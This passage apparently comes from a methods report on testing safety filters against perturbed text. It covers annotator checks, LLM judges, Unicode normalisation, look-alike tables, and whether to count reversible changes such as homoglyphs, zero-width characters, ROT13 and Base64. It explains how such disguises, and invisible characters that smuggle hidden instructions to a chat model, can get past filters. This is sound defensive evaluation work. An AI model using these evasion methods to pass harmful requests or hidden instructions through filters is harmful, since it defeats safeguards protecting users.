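Typos show this second kind of error most clearly. In *Prototype Transformer*, Yordanov, Forasassi and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 3,500 sentence pairs that they describe as meaning-preserving and filtered with a cut-off of 0.75. They also measured edit distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other.

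| Change | Average similarity | Average edit distance |
|---|---|---|
| One-letter typo | 0.775 | 1.03 |
| Synonym | 0.828 | 5.89 |
| Singular to plural and similar | 0.881 | 1.00 |
| Regional spelling | 0.956 | 1.20 |

A similarity cut-off of 0.8 would reject the average typo and keep the average synonym, even though readers can usually correct a one-letter typo and a synonym may change the meaning. This is probably because sentence encoders are themselves sensitive to character noise, as Tao and colleagues found. A similarity cut-off therefore tends to remove the typos that most disrupt language models, which are the ones a robustness test is meant to find.

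Edit distance doesn't depend on a language model, but it doesn't measure meaning. "Hug" and "mug" are one edit apart, while writing "library" in full-width letters takes seven edits and changes nothing for the reader. Wang and colleagues discarded word-level alterations that changed more than 15% of the words. This keeps texts recognisable, but the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues suggests that such a cap does little to protect the label. In the survey, the number of altered words had no measurable effect on how often people chose the original label, although texts with more altered words seemed less clear and further from the original meaning.

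### A language model as judge

A language model can judge whether two texts mean the same thing, which is far cheaper than asking people. The most detailed recent example is the evaluation of *perturber*, the IBM tool with 68 perturbations in 11 families. The tool applies one perturbation at a time, and the same settings always give the same output, except for changes written by a language model. Tran presents the tool as "semantics-preserving" and, unusually for such tools, tested whether it preserves meaning.

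Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare 313 pairs of original and altered texts, with three answers per pair. The rate of "same meaning" answers was 1.00 for formatting (such as line breaks), normalisation (such as curly for straight quotation marks) and padding (such as extra spaces at either end). It was 0.74 for word-level changes, which include typos, synonyms and dropped words.

The catalogue also marks each perturbation as in scope or out of scope. A perturbation is in scope if it changes the surface of the text naturally, in a way a real user could, and keeps the meaning. Homoglyphs are in scope, even though people also use them to deceive, because the text reads the same and contains no added instruction. Eight entries are out of scope, for reasons such as inserting hidden instructions. The mean same-meaning rate was 0.67 for in-scope perturbations and 0.15 for out-of-scope ones.

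A high rate could mean only that the judge answers "same" whenever two texts look alike. To guard against this, Tran also recorded edit distance, scaled to text length. The median was 0.13 for character-level changes and reached 0.52 for rewrites by a language model, so the perturbations had visibly altered the texts. Tran considered embedding similarity, the cosine score described above, as the second measure, but it ranked the pairs too much as the judge did, with a rank correlation of 0.57 (1 means identical order and 0 no relation). Edit distance had a correlation of −0.37 with the judge's ranking, which Tran calls nearly independent.

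That description is generous. The squared correlations show that embedding similarity shares about 32% of its variation in rank with the judge, and edit distance about 14%. Edit distance is the better measure to use alongside the judge because it overlaps less, but the judge still tended to answer "different" more often when more of the text had changed. Neither correlation shows that the judge was right, because neither compares its answers with those of human readers.

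The tool's changes are supposed to preserve meaning, but the in-scope mean is only 0.67. Taken literally, that means a third of the verdicts went against the label. Some of these verdicts are easy to explain. One family of changes rewrites the structure of JSON, a data format, and its score is based on very few pairs. Another puts an emotional plea or something similar before the text, and Tran accepts that the judge could reasonably read this as a different message. Both families are still marked in scope, so the in-scope flag shows what the tool's maker intended, not whether a change passed the check.

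The low score for character-level changes is more awkward, because a verdict of "different" is wrong if a reader still recovers the meaning. Tran says readers do, and describes the score as low by design because these changes alter the surface on purpose. The judge is a language model that receives broken tokens, as a filter does, so its verdicts are least reliable for look-alike letters and similar disguises, which a filter test is especially likely to include.

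The 0.74 for word-level changes probably includes some real changes of meaning, since this family swaps words such as "its" and "it's" and drops common words. The judge may also have been too lenient sometimes. It accepted a rewrite of "What is the capital of France" that begins "Why did the capital of France". The paper prints only the beginning of that rewrite, though, and the rest may justify accepting it.

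All 313 pairs came from six short original texts, which Tran says were too few to validate individual perturbations. The published examples are also harmless sentences, such as the question about France, and the judge compared meanings without reference to any policy. "Semantics-preserving" is therefore best read as the perturbations' design goal. Someone testing a safety filter can use the catalogue as a list of candidates, then check each one on their own harmful and harmless texts.

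A judge model is more useful if it labels each text separately under the written policy, without seeing the clean version. It should also be unrelated to the filter. If both misread words with spaces between the letters, the judge would mark those texts as spoiled, and the tester would delete the misses that the test was meant to find. Before relying on the judge, the tester should compare its labels with people's labels on a sample that includes difficult cases, such as "dim" and "faint". The out-of-scope perturbations were an easier test because an added instruction is hard to overlook.

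### A procedure for checking

For most filter tests, people can check enough of the altered texts by hand. The following procedure uses two annotators who know the policy. The exact numbers are a matter of judgement, but the tester should set them before running the filter, because it is tempting to find fault with an altered text after the filter has missed it.

1. Have both annotators label the clean texts, and alter only those on which they agree with each other and with the recorded label.
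2. For each perturbation, draw 100 altered harmful texts and 100 altered harmless ones at random. Mix in 20 clean texts of each kind.
3. Have the annotators work separately. They label each text under the policy or mark it as unreadable. They see neither the clean version nor the filter's verdict, and no annotator gets two versions of the same text in one session.
4. Drop an altered text if either annotator chooses a label that differs from the original, or marks it as unreadable when the claim requires human readers.
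5. If more than 10% of the harmful or the harmless texts fail, beyond the failure rate of the clean texts in the mix, use a gentler setting, replace the perturbation, or check every text in that group.
6. Compute the filter's scores on the texts that remain, and compute its clean scores on the clean versions of the same texts.

A sample of 100 altered texts is enough to reveal serious problems but not to rule out small ones. If none of the 100 fails, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. If ten fail, it is probably between 6% and 17%. Checking every item is safer for paraphrases and synonyms, because each text can go wrong in its own way. A sample is enough for encoding changes that look identical on screen.

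The annotators should not see the clean version because someone who has just read a sentence can make sense of almost any garbled copy of it. The clean texts in the mix show how often the annotators make mistakes. Participants in Dyrmishi and colleagues' survey mislabelled 11% of unaltered reviews. If two annotators independently made errors at that rate, both would be right 0.888², or 79%, of the time, and step 4 would throw out about a fifth of the good texts. Training the annotators on the policy helps reduce these errors, as does the selection in step 1.

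Fernleaf might report its results for synonym swaps as follows, again with invented numbers. The tester altered 100 harmful messages. Both annotators agreed that 15 no longer broke the policy, at least one found 2 others unreadable, and they disagreed about another 5. Excluding these 22 left 78. The filter missed 30 of the 100 altered messages (30%), but only 12 of the remaining 78 (15%). It missed 8 of the clean versions of those 78 (10%). Fernleaf publishes the reasons for all 22 exclusions and the miss rates before and after them, because some of the 5 disputed messages may still have been harmful.

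## Which changes preprocessing can undo, and at what cost

Many services run incoming text through a normaliser, a preprocessing step that maps variant spellings or encodings to one standard form, before passing it to the filter. Even if an alteration preserves the text's label, the normaliser may remove it completely, in which case the filter receives the same input as it would for the clean text. A tester therefore needs to know which perturbations the normaliser removes and how it affects ordinary text.

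### A definition of "undone"

Let x be the clean text, x′ the altered text and N the normaliser. The normaliser undoes the change if

N(x′) = N(x)

When this holds, a filter that always gives the same score to the same input must give the same verdict on both texts, so the tester doesn't need to run the filter.

A normaliser N undoes a change to a clean text x if N(x′) = N(x), where x′ is the changed text. It doesn't have to restore x, because normalisers change clean texts too. Suppose the clean text is "The library closes in ½ hour", and the tester hides a zero-width space in "library". A normaliser that deletes invisible characters and expands single-character fractions turns both texts into "The library closes in 1⁄2 hour". This differs from the clean text, but the filter receives the same input either way.

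In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) tested nine detectors of AI-written text, which are classifiers but not safety filters, on two collections of human and machine writing, RAID and DetectRL. They altered the texts in many ways, from inserting zero-width characters to substituting synonyms, and checked how much a normaliser could repair. After zero-width insertion, the normaliser restored 97% of the RAID documents byte for byte. The other 3% differed from their originals only because it had also converted some characters that the originals already contained, so by the definition above it undid the insertion in every RAID document.

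The condition also holds for any text the perturbation left unchanged. In Shill and Nandi's misspelling test, 22% of documents matched their originals because the program found nothing to misspell. A tester who forgot to exclude these documents would wrongly count them as repaired by the normaliser.

Even a useless normaliser can meet the condition N(x′) = N(x). One that deletes all text undoes every perturbation in this sense, because both outputs are empty. A more realistic normaliser that lowercases all text undoes random capitals, but it also merges "US" with "us". Anyone who calls a change reversible should therefore name the normaliser and report what it does to clean text.

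### Changes that a fixed rule undoes

Unicode, the standard that gives each character a number, often allows more than one way to write the same letter. Gorman and Pinter (2024) explain in *Døñ't Tòuch Mý Dïąçrıtīcs* that "é" can be a single character or a plain "e" followed by a separate accent mark. The two look identical on screen, but a program that compares them character by character treats them as different.

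Unicode defines four normalisation forms to deal with this, and two matter most here. NFC splits accented characters into their parts and recombines them, so both versions of "é" become the single character. It merges only sequences with the same meaning and appearance, so it does very little harm. NFKC also merges characters that look different but can have the same meaning, such as full-width and ordinary letters. This is riskier because the difference in appearance sometimes matters. For example, NFKC turns "10²" into "102", which would be a problem for a homework-help service like Fernleaf if the chat model received the normalised text.

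These differences also arise by accident. Gorman and Pinter found the same Hindi word encoded in two ways in a published collection of parsed sentences. When they applied NFKC to the training and test text, a parser's score rose from 87.09 to 87.38 out of 100. Some tokenizers already do this kind of conversion, including one in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison. A tester should check whether the filter's tokenizer does, since the filter may already handle part of the normalisation.

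Neither normalisation form undoes homoglyph substitutions, because Unicode treats look-alikes such as Cyrillic "а" and Latin "a" as unrelated letters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (Mady, Li and colleagues, 2026), which describes another detector of AI-written text, therefore adds a separate look-alike table to its normaliser.

Invisible characters need a different rule, which is to delete them. This worked almost perfectly in Shill and Nandi's test. With zero-width characters in the text, one detector flagged 98.5% of human documents as machine-written, and three others detected almost no machine-written documents. After normalisation, all nine detectors returned to their usual detection rates, and the first detector's false alarm rate fell back to 1.0%.

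Extra spaces between words are just as easy to repair, by replacing each run of spaces with a single space. On texts with extra spaces, the nine detectors kept between 0% and 92% of their usual detection rate without this step, and at least 90% with it. The step doesn't repair spaces inside words, as in "l i b r a r y", or missing spaces. It can also remove useful structure, such as indentation in code. One of the nine detectors raised more false alarms on clean human text once the normaliser included this step.

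### Look-alike tables

A look-alike table lists characters and the letters they imitate. The normaliser replaces each listed character with the matching letter, so it misses any look-alike that the table omits. Shill and Nandi's table has 47 entries, mostly Cyrillic and Greek letters that resemble Latin ones. They designed it around the homoglyphs in RAID, where it reversed 99.3% of the substituted characters. On DetectRL, where other researchers had chosen the look-alikes, it reversed only 61.8%.

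Even on RAID, the normaliser restored only 31% of the homoglyph documents exactly. Shill and Nandi traced this to one missing entry in the normaliser's table. RAID replaces capital "I" with either a Greek or a Cyrillic look-alike, and the table contains only the Greek one. A document can therefore come back with a single wrong letter and fail the condition N(x′) = N(x). Exact reversal guarantees an unchanged verdict, but these near misses rarely affected the verdict either, as the detectors recovered 86% to 104% of their usual detection rate.

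Unicode publishes a longer list, and Shill and Nandi tried the 1,861 entries in it that map to basic Latin characters.

| | Curated table | Full Unicode table |
|---|---|---|
| Substituted characters reversed, DetectRL | 61.8% | 98.0% |
| Substituted characters reversed, RAID | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Clean documents altered, DetectRL | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| Clean documents altered, RAID | 2.8% | 15.3% |
| Detectors with more false alarms on clean human text | 0 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

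Shill and Nandi compare the 98.0% with the results for the four detectors and conclude that the larger table is worse, but the two figures seem to come from different collections. The false alarms appear to come from RAID, where the larger table could add almost nothing because the curated one already matched the perturbation. The larger table would be easier to justify when the tester doesn't know which look-alikes to expect.

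The setting with the full table also repaired extra spaces, which a look-alike table can't do, so it apparently collapsed spaces too. One of the four detectors also raised more false alarms when Shill and Nandi combined the curated table with space collapsing, so collapsing spaces may have caused that detector's extra false alarms.

There is still good reason to be wary of the full table, because it was designed for another use. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2025) covers identifiers such as web addresses, where one look-alike letter can send a user to the wrong site. To compare two identifiers, a program converts each into a "skeleton". It splits characters into their parts, replaces each with its standard look-alike and splits them again, according to the documentation for a programming library, docs.rs' *intl 0.2.2*. Two identifiers are confusable if their skeletons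 match. This is the same kind of comparison as N(x′) = N(x), and the skeleton only has to be consistent, not readable.

A filter, however, has to read the output. Shill and Nandi note that the full table maps a look-alike of capital "I" to a lower-case "l", so "In" becomes "ln" and the filter still receives a broken word. The developer paultendo, in *confusable detection without nfkc*, describes a team that dropped the mapping from "m" to "rn" because it caused false matches. A normaliser that applied that mapping to ordinary text would turn "moment" into "rnornent".

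### Why the order of the steps matters

Shill and Nandi's normaliser removes invisible characters, applies the look-alike table, and then applies NFKC. The example below follows that order and adds space collapsing at the end. "[zw]" stands for a zero-width space, and each "·" stands for one ordinary space where the tester doubled a space.

| Step | Text afterwards |
|---|---|
| Altered text, with full-width "l" and "i" and a Cyrillic "а" | The ｌｉ[zw]brаry··closes at noon |
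| Delete invisible characters | The ｌｉbrаry··closes at noon |
| Apply the look-alike table | The ｌｉbrary··closes at noon |
| Apply NFKC | The library··closes at noon |
| Collapse spaces | The library closes at noon |

A different order would have worked here, but small changes to the text can make it fail. If a zero-width space separates two ordinary spaces, a program that collapses repeated spaces first leaves both in place, and deleting the zero-width space then creates a double space.

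Lower-casing too early causes a similar problem. Shill and Nandi's table converts Cyrillic capital "Н", which looks like Latin "H", but has no entry for the lower-case "н", which looks like a small capital H. A normaliser that applied the table before lower-casing would turn a disguised "Нelp" into "help", but one that lower-cased first would produce "нelp", which the table can't convert. The team that paultendo describes applies its look-alike step before changing case for this kind of reason.

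Two preprocessing steps can also map the same character to different letters. NFKC turns the long "ſ" of old printed books into "s", while Unicode's look-alike list turns it into "f". "Congreſs" therefore becomes "Congress" or "Congrefs", depending on which step comes first.

Running the normaliser twice can quickly reveal some of these faults. If the second run changes the output of the first, a later step has created something that an earlier step should have handled. Mady and colleagues report that their normaliser passes this check. The check wouldn't catch "Congrefs", though, because a second run would leave it unchanged.

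### Changes that need a guess

A spelling checker has to guess the intended word. Salesky, Etter and Post (2021), in *Robust Open-Vocabulary Translation from Visual Text Representations*, tested spelling correction as preprocessing for machine translation. They altered every suitable word in a set of sentences, ran the Google Docs spelling checker on them, and translated the corrected text into English. The scores below are in BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality where higher is better.

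| Language and change | Clean | Altered | Altered, then spellchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| French, neighbouring letters swapped | 36.7 | 2.4 | 23.8 |
| German, neighbouring letters swapped | 33.6 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Korean, letters inside words scrambled | 17.0 | 12.6 | 10.3 |
| French, numbers in place of letters | 36.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Russian, Latin look-alikes | 25.4 | 1.6 | 2.1 |

The same checker repaired more than half the damage in French and none in German. It made the damage worse in Korean, and Salesky and colleagues point out that one wrong correction can make the checker more likely to get the next word wrong. These conditions were extreme, and the checker would have far more intact context with a typo in only one word out of forty.

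Spellchecking can also harm a model that already handles typos well. Salesky and colleagues built a second translation system that processes text as an image, so swapped letters affect it much less. Spellchecking German text with swapped letters lowered this system's score from 25.9 to 14.1. A safety filter that handles typos well could lose accuracy in the same way.

A spelling checker misses typos that produce another correctly spelt word, such as "weak" for "week", because only the rest of the sentence shows the error. It may also "correct" a surname or slang term in clean text, which in a safety test could create or remove a harmful word.

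Text with spaces between its letters can also be ambiguous, since "n o w h e r e" could be "nowhere" or "now here". Wider gaps between words would show where each word ends, but a normaliser loses this information if it collapses the spaces first. Digits are ambiguous too, since "1" stands for "i" in "l1brary" and for "l" in "he1p". Cutting every run of repeated letters to a single letter turns "nooon" into "non" instead of "noon", and it changes "good" to "god".

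Górski, Jakalak and Jakubowski (2026), in *Baszta*, measured how much such repairs help a safety filter. Baszta is a small Polish model that decides separately whether a text contains hate, vulgarity, sexual content, crime or self-harm. Its normaliser converts Cyrillic and Greek look-alikes, closes gaps inside words, shortens repeated letters and turns digits back into letters, but leaves web addresses, email addresses and genuine numbers unchanged. Górski and colleagues altered 520 harmful prompts in six ways and ran the filter with and without the normaliser.

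The reported metrics are macro F1 and a flip rate. F1 combines the share of texts in a category that the filter finds with the share of its flags that are correct, giving a number between 0 and 1. Macro F1 is the average over the five categories, and it was 0.496 on the clean prompts.

| Change | Macro F1, without → with normaliser | Flip rate, without → with normaliser |
|---|---|---|
| Homoglyphs | 0.477 → 0.496 | 5.5% → 0.0% |
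| Digits for letters | 0.415 → 0.471 | 7.1% → 2.4% |
| Spaces inside words | 0.409 → 0.485 | 10.0% → 2.4% |
| Repeated letters | 0.296 → 0.476 | 14.6% → 3.0% |
| Accents removed | 0.486 → 0.486 | 2.6% → 2.6% |
| Heavy combination | 0.343 → 0.426 | 12.4% → 7.8% |
| Average | 0.405 → 0.473 | 8.7% → 3.0% |

The normaliser recovered about three quarters of the lost F1 and removed about two thirds of the flips. It removed every flip caused by homoglyphs, which can be reversed with a lookup table. Changes that can only be reversed by guessing still had flip rates between 2.4% and 3.0%, and the combination of changes had a higher remaining rate than any single change.

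The flip rate counts each category decision separately. With 520 prompts and five categories there are 2,600 decisions, so the average fell from about 226 changed decisions to 78. The share of prompts with at least one changed decision could be higher than the percentages in the table. Macro F1 is less reliable than the flip rate because some categories contain very few prompts. In one test split of these prompts, only four were vulgar, but that category made up a fifth of the average.

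Górski and colleagues call their test a "partly closed loop" because they wrote both the alterations and the code that reverses them, and had used three of the six alterations to train the filter. The results therefore show that the normaliser works on disguises its makers can produce, but provide little evidence about how it would handle an attacker who adapts to it. Shill and Nandi's 47-entry table did far worse on look-alikes that somebody else had chosen, which suggests how much this can matter.

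The test also can't measure how many false alarms the normaliser adds, because all 520 prompts are harmful. The only false positives that can lower F1 are category errors, such as putting a crime prompt in the hate category. This gap is important for Baszta because, at the same threshold settings, the filter flagged 10.9% of harmless texts in one Polish dataset and 85.5% in another. A normaliser that turned odd but innocent strings into rude words could raise these rates without changing the test's results.

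### Changes that stay in the text

Shill and Nandi's normaliser restored no documents after synonym substitution had replaced about a fifth of the words. Character rules can't detect this change because the new words are ordinary ones. A normaliser could replace each group of synonyms with one word, but merging "dim" with "faint" would lose the insult in Fernleaf's example.

Synonyms cut the detection rate of Binoculars from 74% to 30%. Binoculars measures how predictable the words are to a language model. The rates of the two detectors trained on labelled examples, as most safety filters are, fell less, from 24% to 16% and from 23% to 17%. Synonyms may therefore harm a safety filter less than the Binoculars result suggests, but no amount of character cleaning would undo the loss.

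A more ambitious option is to have a language model rewrite every message before the classifier reads it, so that different wordings end up closer together. Shill and Nandi tried this with 100 human-written and 100 machine-written documents, paraphrasing each five times. The chance that a detector scored a machine-written text above a human one fell from 95% to 81%, because rewriting hid the writing style that the detector relies on. A safety filter relies on meaning, so it might fare better, but a rewrite could also change the meaning and soften a harmful request into a harmless one.

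The perturbations fall into four groups. The table assumes a normaliser for English that leaves most ordinary text alone.

| Group | Perturbations | Main risk of repairing them |
|---|---|---|
| Undone exactly by rule | Alternative codes for a letter, full-width letters, zero-width characters, extra spaces between words, changed capitals | The rule merges texts that differ for a reason, such as "10²" and "102" |
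| Undone with a table | Homoglyphs | The table lacks an entry, or converts letters that belong in the text |
| Undone only by guessing | Most typos, spaces inside words, digits for letters, repeated letters, missing accents | The normaliser picks the wrong word or "corrects" a clean text |
| Not undone | Synonyms, paraphrases, indirect wording, typos that produce another real word | A rewrite that tries to undo them may change the meaning |

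A program can decode a 13-place letter shift exactly, but it first has to recognise that the text is enciphered and identify the cipher. A fixed rule is nearly enough for this when messages are long and only one known cipher is in use, but the program has to guess when messages are short and many ciphers are possible.

A tester can measure how often preprocessing undoes a perturbation by running the actual normaliser on the original and perturbed versions of each text and calculating the percentage of pairs whose outputs match. This percentage may differ from the table. For example, a pipeline without a mapping for look-alike characters undoes no homoglyphs, even if they would be easy to undo.

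### Damage to other languages

Preprocessing rules that are almost harmless in English, such as deleting invisible characters, can change the meaning of text in other languages. Persian uses an invisible character, the zero-width non-joiner, to stop two letters from connecting. In an example from the Unicode Consortium, the same letters mean "names" without this character and "a letter" with it. A Malayalam word for "eyewitness" is misspelt without it, and the name "Sri Lanka" in Sinhala looks wrong without a related character. The Consortium recommends that systems supporting these languages allow such characters only where they are needed. A normaliser can do something similar by deleting them between Latin letters and keeping them where they change how a word looks.

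Removing accents does similar damage. Gorman and Pinter give the example of the Greek words νόμος ("law") and νομός ("county"), which become identical without their accents. Restoring accents is hard because a program has to infer them from context. Gorman and Pinter cite restoration error rates of just over 10% of words for Hebrew, about the same for Arabic, and more than 40% for Vietnamese.

Whether removing accents and vowel marks helps depends on the language and the model. Arabic and Hebrew writers normally leave out most vowel marks, so text that includes them is unusual and takes far more tokens. In one of Gorman and Pinter's examples, a Hebrew sentence takes 98 tokens with the marks and 42 without. They also cite a medical language model that handled Romanian terms better without accents, which is how people often type them. They still recommend keeping accents in most cases and encoding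 them consistently.

Accents also show how a normaliser can undo a change but worsen the filter's performance on clean text. Górski and colleagues chose not to correct missing accents, partly because their filter already performed well without them. Stripping the accents from every text would have made N(x′) equal N(x) and reduced the flip rate for this change from 2.6% to zero. But the filter would then receive every clean prompt without accents, so its macro F1 on clean text would fall from 0.496 to 0.486, the score it had under the perturbation.

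Look-alike tables are risky wherever people write in more than one alphabet. "Сор" is Russian for "litter", but all three letters have Latin look-alikes, so a table would turn it into "Cop". Converting letters only in words that mix alphabets avoids this, but it misses English words written entirely in Cyrillic look-alikes. A service that receives both languages has to either accept one of these errors or check the surrounding words.

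Mady and colleagues built a normaliser that removes all accents and invisible formatting characters, and it works very well on their data, which is entirely in English. On two English collections with no unusual characters, their detector performed the same to four decimal places with and without it. They warn that the results may not carry over to other scripts. To measure how much the normaliser reduces accuracy for a particular service, the tester can run the service's clean texts through the filter with and without it, and compare the miss and false alarm rates in each language that users write in.

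The service can avoid some of the damage by normalising only the filter's copy of the text. Fernleaf's chat model would then still receive "10²" as the student typed it. But the filter and the chat model would receive different texts, so the normaliser must not delete anything that the chat model could understand and act on.

### Normalising the training data

Mady and colleagues tested whether it helps to normalise a detector's training data as well as the text it reads. They trained detectors on either raw or normalised text, then tested each with and without the normaliser. They used RAID's official test set, which has 672,000 texts and labels that the researchers never saw. The table gives the share of machine-written texts detected at a false alarm rate of 1%.

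| Training text | Text the detector reads in use | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised | Raw | 79.48% |
| Raw | Raw | 93.78% |
| Normalised | Normalised | 94.52% |
| Raw | Normalised | 96.57% |

The normaliser helped when the detector was in use, whichever text the detector had trained on. Normalising the training data did harm, because RAID contains altered copies of the same articles, and normalising turned many of those copies into exact duplicates, which the software then discarded. This reduced a sample of 1,892 rows to 1,223 distinct texts, a loss of 35.4%. The detector was therefore never trained on homoglyphs or zero-width spaces.

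Normalisation affected detection almost entirely through two changes, homoglyphs and zero-width spaces. A detector trained and tested on raw text caught 85.78% of machine-written texts with homoglyphs and 73.80% of those with zero-width spaces. When it was trained on raw text and tested on normalised text, it caught 96.98% of both, the same rate as for unaltered text. When it was trained on normalised text and tested on raw text, it caught 11.05% and 1.12%. Normalisation made almost no difference for the other ten of RAID's twelve categories, including paraphrase and synonyms.

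The evidence against normalising the training data is strong only for detectors that read raw text in use, where performance fell by 14.3 percentage points. When the normaliser also ran in use, performance fell by about 2 points. That drop could easily be chance, because Mady and colleagues trained each version once, and they found that three runs of a single version, differing only in their random starting point, could vary by more than 10 points.

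A filter trained on normalised text may perform very well when its normaliser is running and fail badly without it. If another company licenses the filter and uses it with a different normaliser or none, the earlier test result no longer applies. The tester should record which normaliser ran during the test, including its version and look-alike table, and ask the developer whether the training text went through the same one.

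## Whether to leave reversible changes out of the test

Suppose Fernleaf's pipeline deletes zero-width spaces before a message reaches the filter, and a tester plans to use them as a perturbation. The filter will return the same verdict for each altered message as for the clean one. The tester could drop the perturbation as uninformative, or keep it because people do send such text.

Few authors state a rule for whether to test reversible changes, although the choice can greatly change the headline miss rate. Shill and Nandi come closest, advising people who test detectors of AI-written text to say whether they cleaned the text first and to study the changes that survive cleaning. Tran's scope rule for *perturber* depends on realism and meaning, not on reversibility, so look-alike letters stay in scope. No published suite seems to exclude a change because preprocessing can undo it.

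### The case for leaving them out

If N(x′) = N(x), any filter will give the same verdict on both inputs, however good or bad it is, so the perturbation can't show which filter is more robust. It can only show whether the normaliser works, and comparing N(x′) with N(x) directly tests that with less compute.

Comparing outputs can also cover far more cases than measuring a miss rate can. *Robust Encodings* (2020) describes a preprocessing step that maps many misspellings of a word to a few standard codes. With at most one typo in each word, the sentence "the movie was miserable" has 431,842,320 possible versions, too many to run through a classifier. Because many versions share the same codes, there are often few enough distinct inputs to test them all. The tester can then say whether any of those typos changes the verdict, which a random sample could not establish.

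A failure that a normaliser can fix is easy to fix. Gorman and Pinter point out that Unicode normalisation is simple and fast, and that nearly all modern programming languages include it in their standard libraries. A developer who learns that a filter misses full-width text may be able to fix the problem with one line of code, whereas fixing missed paraphrases may require collecting new examples and retraining the filter. An average that gives both failures equal weight doesn't help the developer decide what to do next.

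Reversible changes can also account for nearly all of a bad result. One of the detectors that Mady and colleagues built caught 95.3% of unaltered machine-written texts but only 79.5% of texts across all twelve of RAID's categories, a shortfall of 15.8 percentage points. This was the detector that had trained on normalised text but read raw text, and so missed most texts with homoglyphs or zero-width spaces. If the twelve categories carry equal weight, the losses on these two contribute

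((95.28 − 11.05) + (95.28 − 1.12)) / 12 ≈ 14.9

of the 15.8 points. When the same detector read normalised text, the whole shortfall was 0.9 points. Someone who saw only the 79.5% could easily conclude that the detector was fragile in general, when nearly all of the loss came from two changes that a normaliser removes.

### The case for keeping them in

An easy fix helps only if someone installs it, and Gorman and Pinter found inconsistent encoding even in professionally developed text collections. Researchers also sometimes propose a fix without testing it. *Adversarial Robustness in Smishing Detection* (2026), which examines detectors of scam text messages, suggests Unicode normalisation as a remedy for look-alike letters but leaves testing it to future work. The paper shows that the detectors can fail on raw text, but not how many failures would remain after normalisation. Leaving look-alikes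 out of the test because a normaliser could handle them would have hidden these failures without fixing them.

The normaliser may also run in the wrong place. MITRE, which maintains a widely used catalogue of software weaknesses, lists this as *CWE-180*, "Validate Before Canonicalize". A program with this weakness checks its input before converting it to standard form, so it can't detect data that becomes invalid during the conversion. In a chat service, the effect depends on which parts of the system receive the normalised text.

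| Where the normaliser runs | The filter reads | The chat model reads | Result for a disguised harmful message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before both | Normalised text | Normalised text | The same verdict as for the clean text |
| On the filter's copy only | Normalised text | Altered text | The same verdict, but the model may read something the filter didn't |
| After the filter | Altered text | Normalised text | The filter may miss a message that the model understands perfectly |
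| Nowhere | Altered text | Altered text | The filter may miss it, and the model may or may not understand it |

The third row can occur even without a separate normaliser. If a service placed an ordinary filter in front of a model whose tokenizer applies NFKC, like the one in Altıntaş and colleagues' comparison, the model would receive a cleaner text than the filter. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025), which examines weaknesses between the stages of language model systems, recommends checking that the safety and production tokenizers treat unusual characters the same way.

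The risk in the second row is that the normaliser deletes something the chat model can use. AWS's *Defending LLM applications against Unicode character smuggling* describes a range of invisible characters that were designed to mark the language of a text but can be used to pass instructions to a language model without a person seeing them. If the normaliser deletes those characters from the filter's copy, the filter judges the visible message correctly but never checks the hidden one. Adding a hidden message doesn't preserve meaning, but the same deletion rule would undo the change and could make it look harmless.

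Ordinary users send reversible changes too. Shill and Nandi note that human writing routinely picks up invisible characters and formatting changes. A suite without reversible changes would have missed the false alarms that zero-width spaces caused in their test. These false alarms matter particularly for a service that doesn't normalise, because the people it wrongly flags have done nothing to disguise their text.

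Some developers have a good reason not to undo a change, as Górski and colleagues had with missing accents. If a tester excluded this perturbation because a normaliser could strip all accents, the results would hide a weakness that the developers had knowingly accepted.

Failures on raw text give some information about the classifier, because they show how well it copes when the normaliser is off or its table lacks an entry. With no normaliser running, Mady and colleagues' detectors coped far better with homoglyphs after training on raw text than after training on normalised text. Raw results are worth knowing, but they measure the classifier as a backup to the normaliser and shouldn't be averaged with results for the system in normal use.

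### Reversible in principle, or reversed by this pipeline

Most of this disagreement arises because "reversible" can mean either that a change could be undone in principle or that the system being tested does undo it. People who would exclude reversible changes assume that a particular normaliser N runs before the filter and produces the same text from the changed input as from the original, so that N(x′) = N(x). The arguments for including them mostly concern systems where the normaliser is missing, incomplete or in the wrong place, so both sides can be right.

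A cipher that shifts each letter 13 places loses no information, but neither NFKC nor a look-alike table will turn "yvoenel" back into "library", because "yvoenel" already consists of ordinary Latin letters. The filter therefore receives the text still enciphered. A tester who excluded every change that loses no information would drop this cipher from the test without any evidence that the service can handle it.

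The same applies to standard computer encodings. *Signing the Transaction but Not the Decision* (2026) includes a coverage list for a scanner that checks text for malicious instructions in a payment system for AI agents. The scanner detects homoglyphs, zero-width characters and full-width letters without modification. It needs an extra decoding step for Base64, which represents data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols, and for the encoding used in web addresses. Both encodings are exactly reversible. Text encoded several times would require a program that keeps decoding until nothing changes and scans each result. The paper includes no tests of such combinations. AWS's *Protect your generative AI applications against encoding-based attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* likewise treats Base64, the 13-place shift and Morse code as threats in their own right.

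Conversely, a normaliser can cancel a change that loses information. Putting a text entirely in lower case destroys information, but a normaliser that lower-cases everything gives the same output for the original and the changed text. The tester therefore has to compare the real normaliser's outputs for both texts, because knowing whether a perturbation loses information isn't enough.

*Antares-Smaug* (Khan and P, 2026) shows how much the results can depend on the normaliser. Khan and P used synthetic data to test a model that chooses among listed options, and altered the text with various Unicode changes. The model lost 34.9% of its previously correct answers without a normaliser, 23.7% with a narrow one and 1.5% with a broad one. Khan and P wrote the broad one knowing which kinds of change they would test, so 1.5% is probably optimistic for changes they hadn't thought of. With the narrow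 normaliser, a tester who left these changes out as "reversible" would have missed the loss of almost a quarter of the previously correct answers.

A perturbation's name can also be misleading. DetectRL's homoglyph perturbation swaps words as well as letters. After normalisation, Shill and Nandi's detectors recovered between 16% and 91% of their usual detection rate on it, compared with at least 86% on RAID's homoglyphs. A tester who excluded "homoglyphs" by name would also exclude word changes that no table of look-alike characters can undo.

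### One filter, three averages

An invented example shows how much the choice can matter. A tester applies ten perturbations to the same harmful messages. Fernleaf's normaliser exactly undoes four of them. Without the normaliser, Fernleaf's filter misses 60% of messages under each of those four and 20% under each of the other six. It misses 5% of clean messages, and the normaliser changes neither this figure nor the results for the other six. The tester could report any of three averages:

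- Raw text, all ten perturbations: (4 × 60 + 6 × 20) / 10 = 36%
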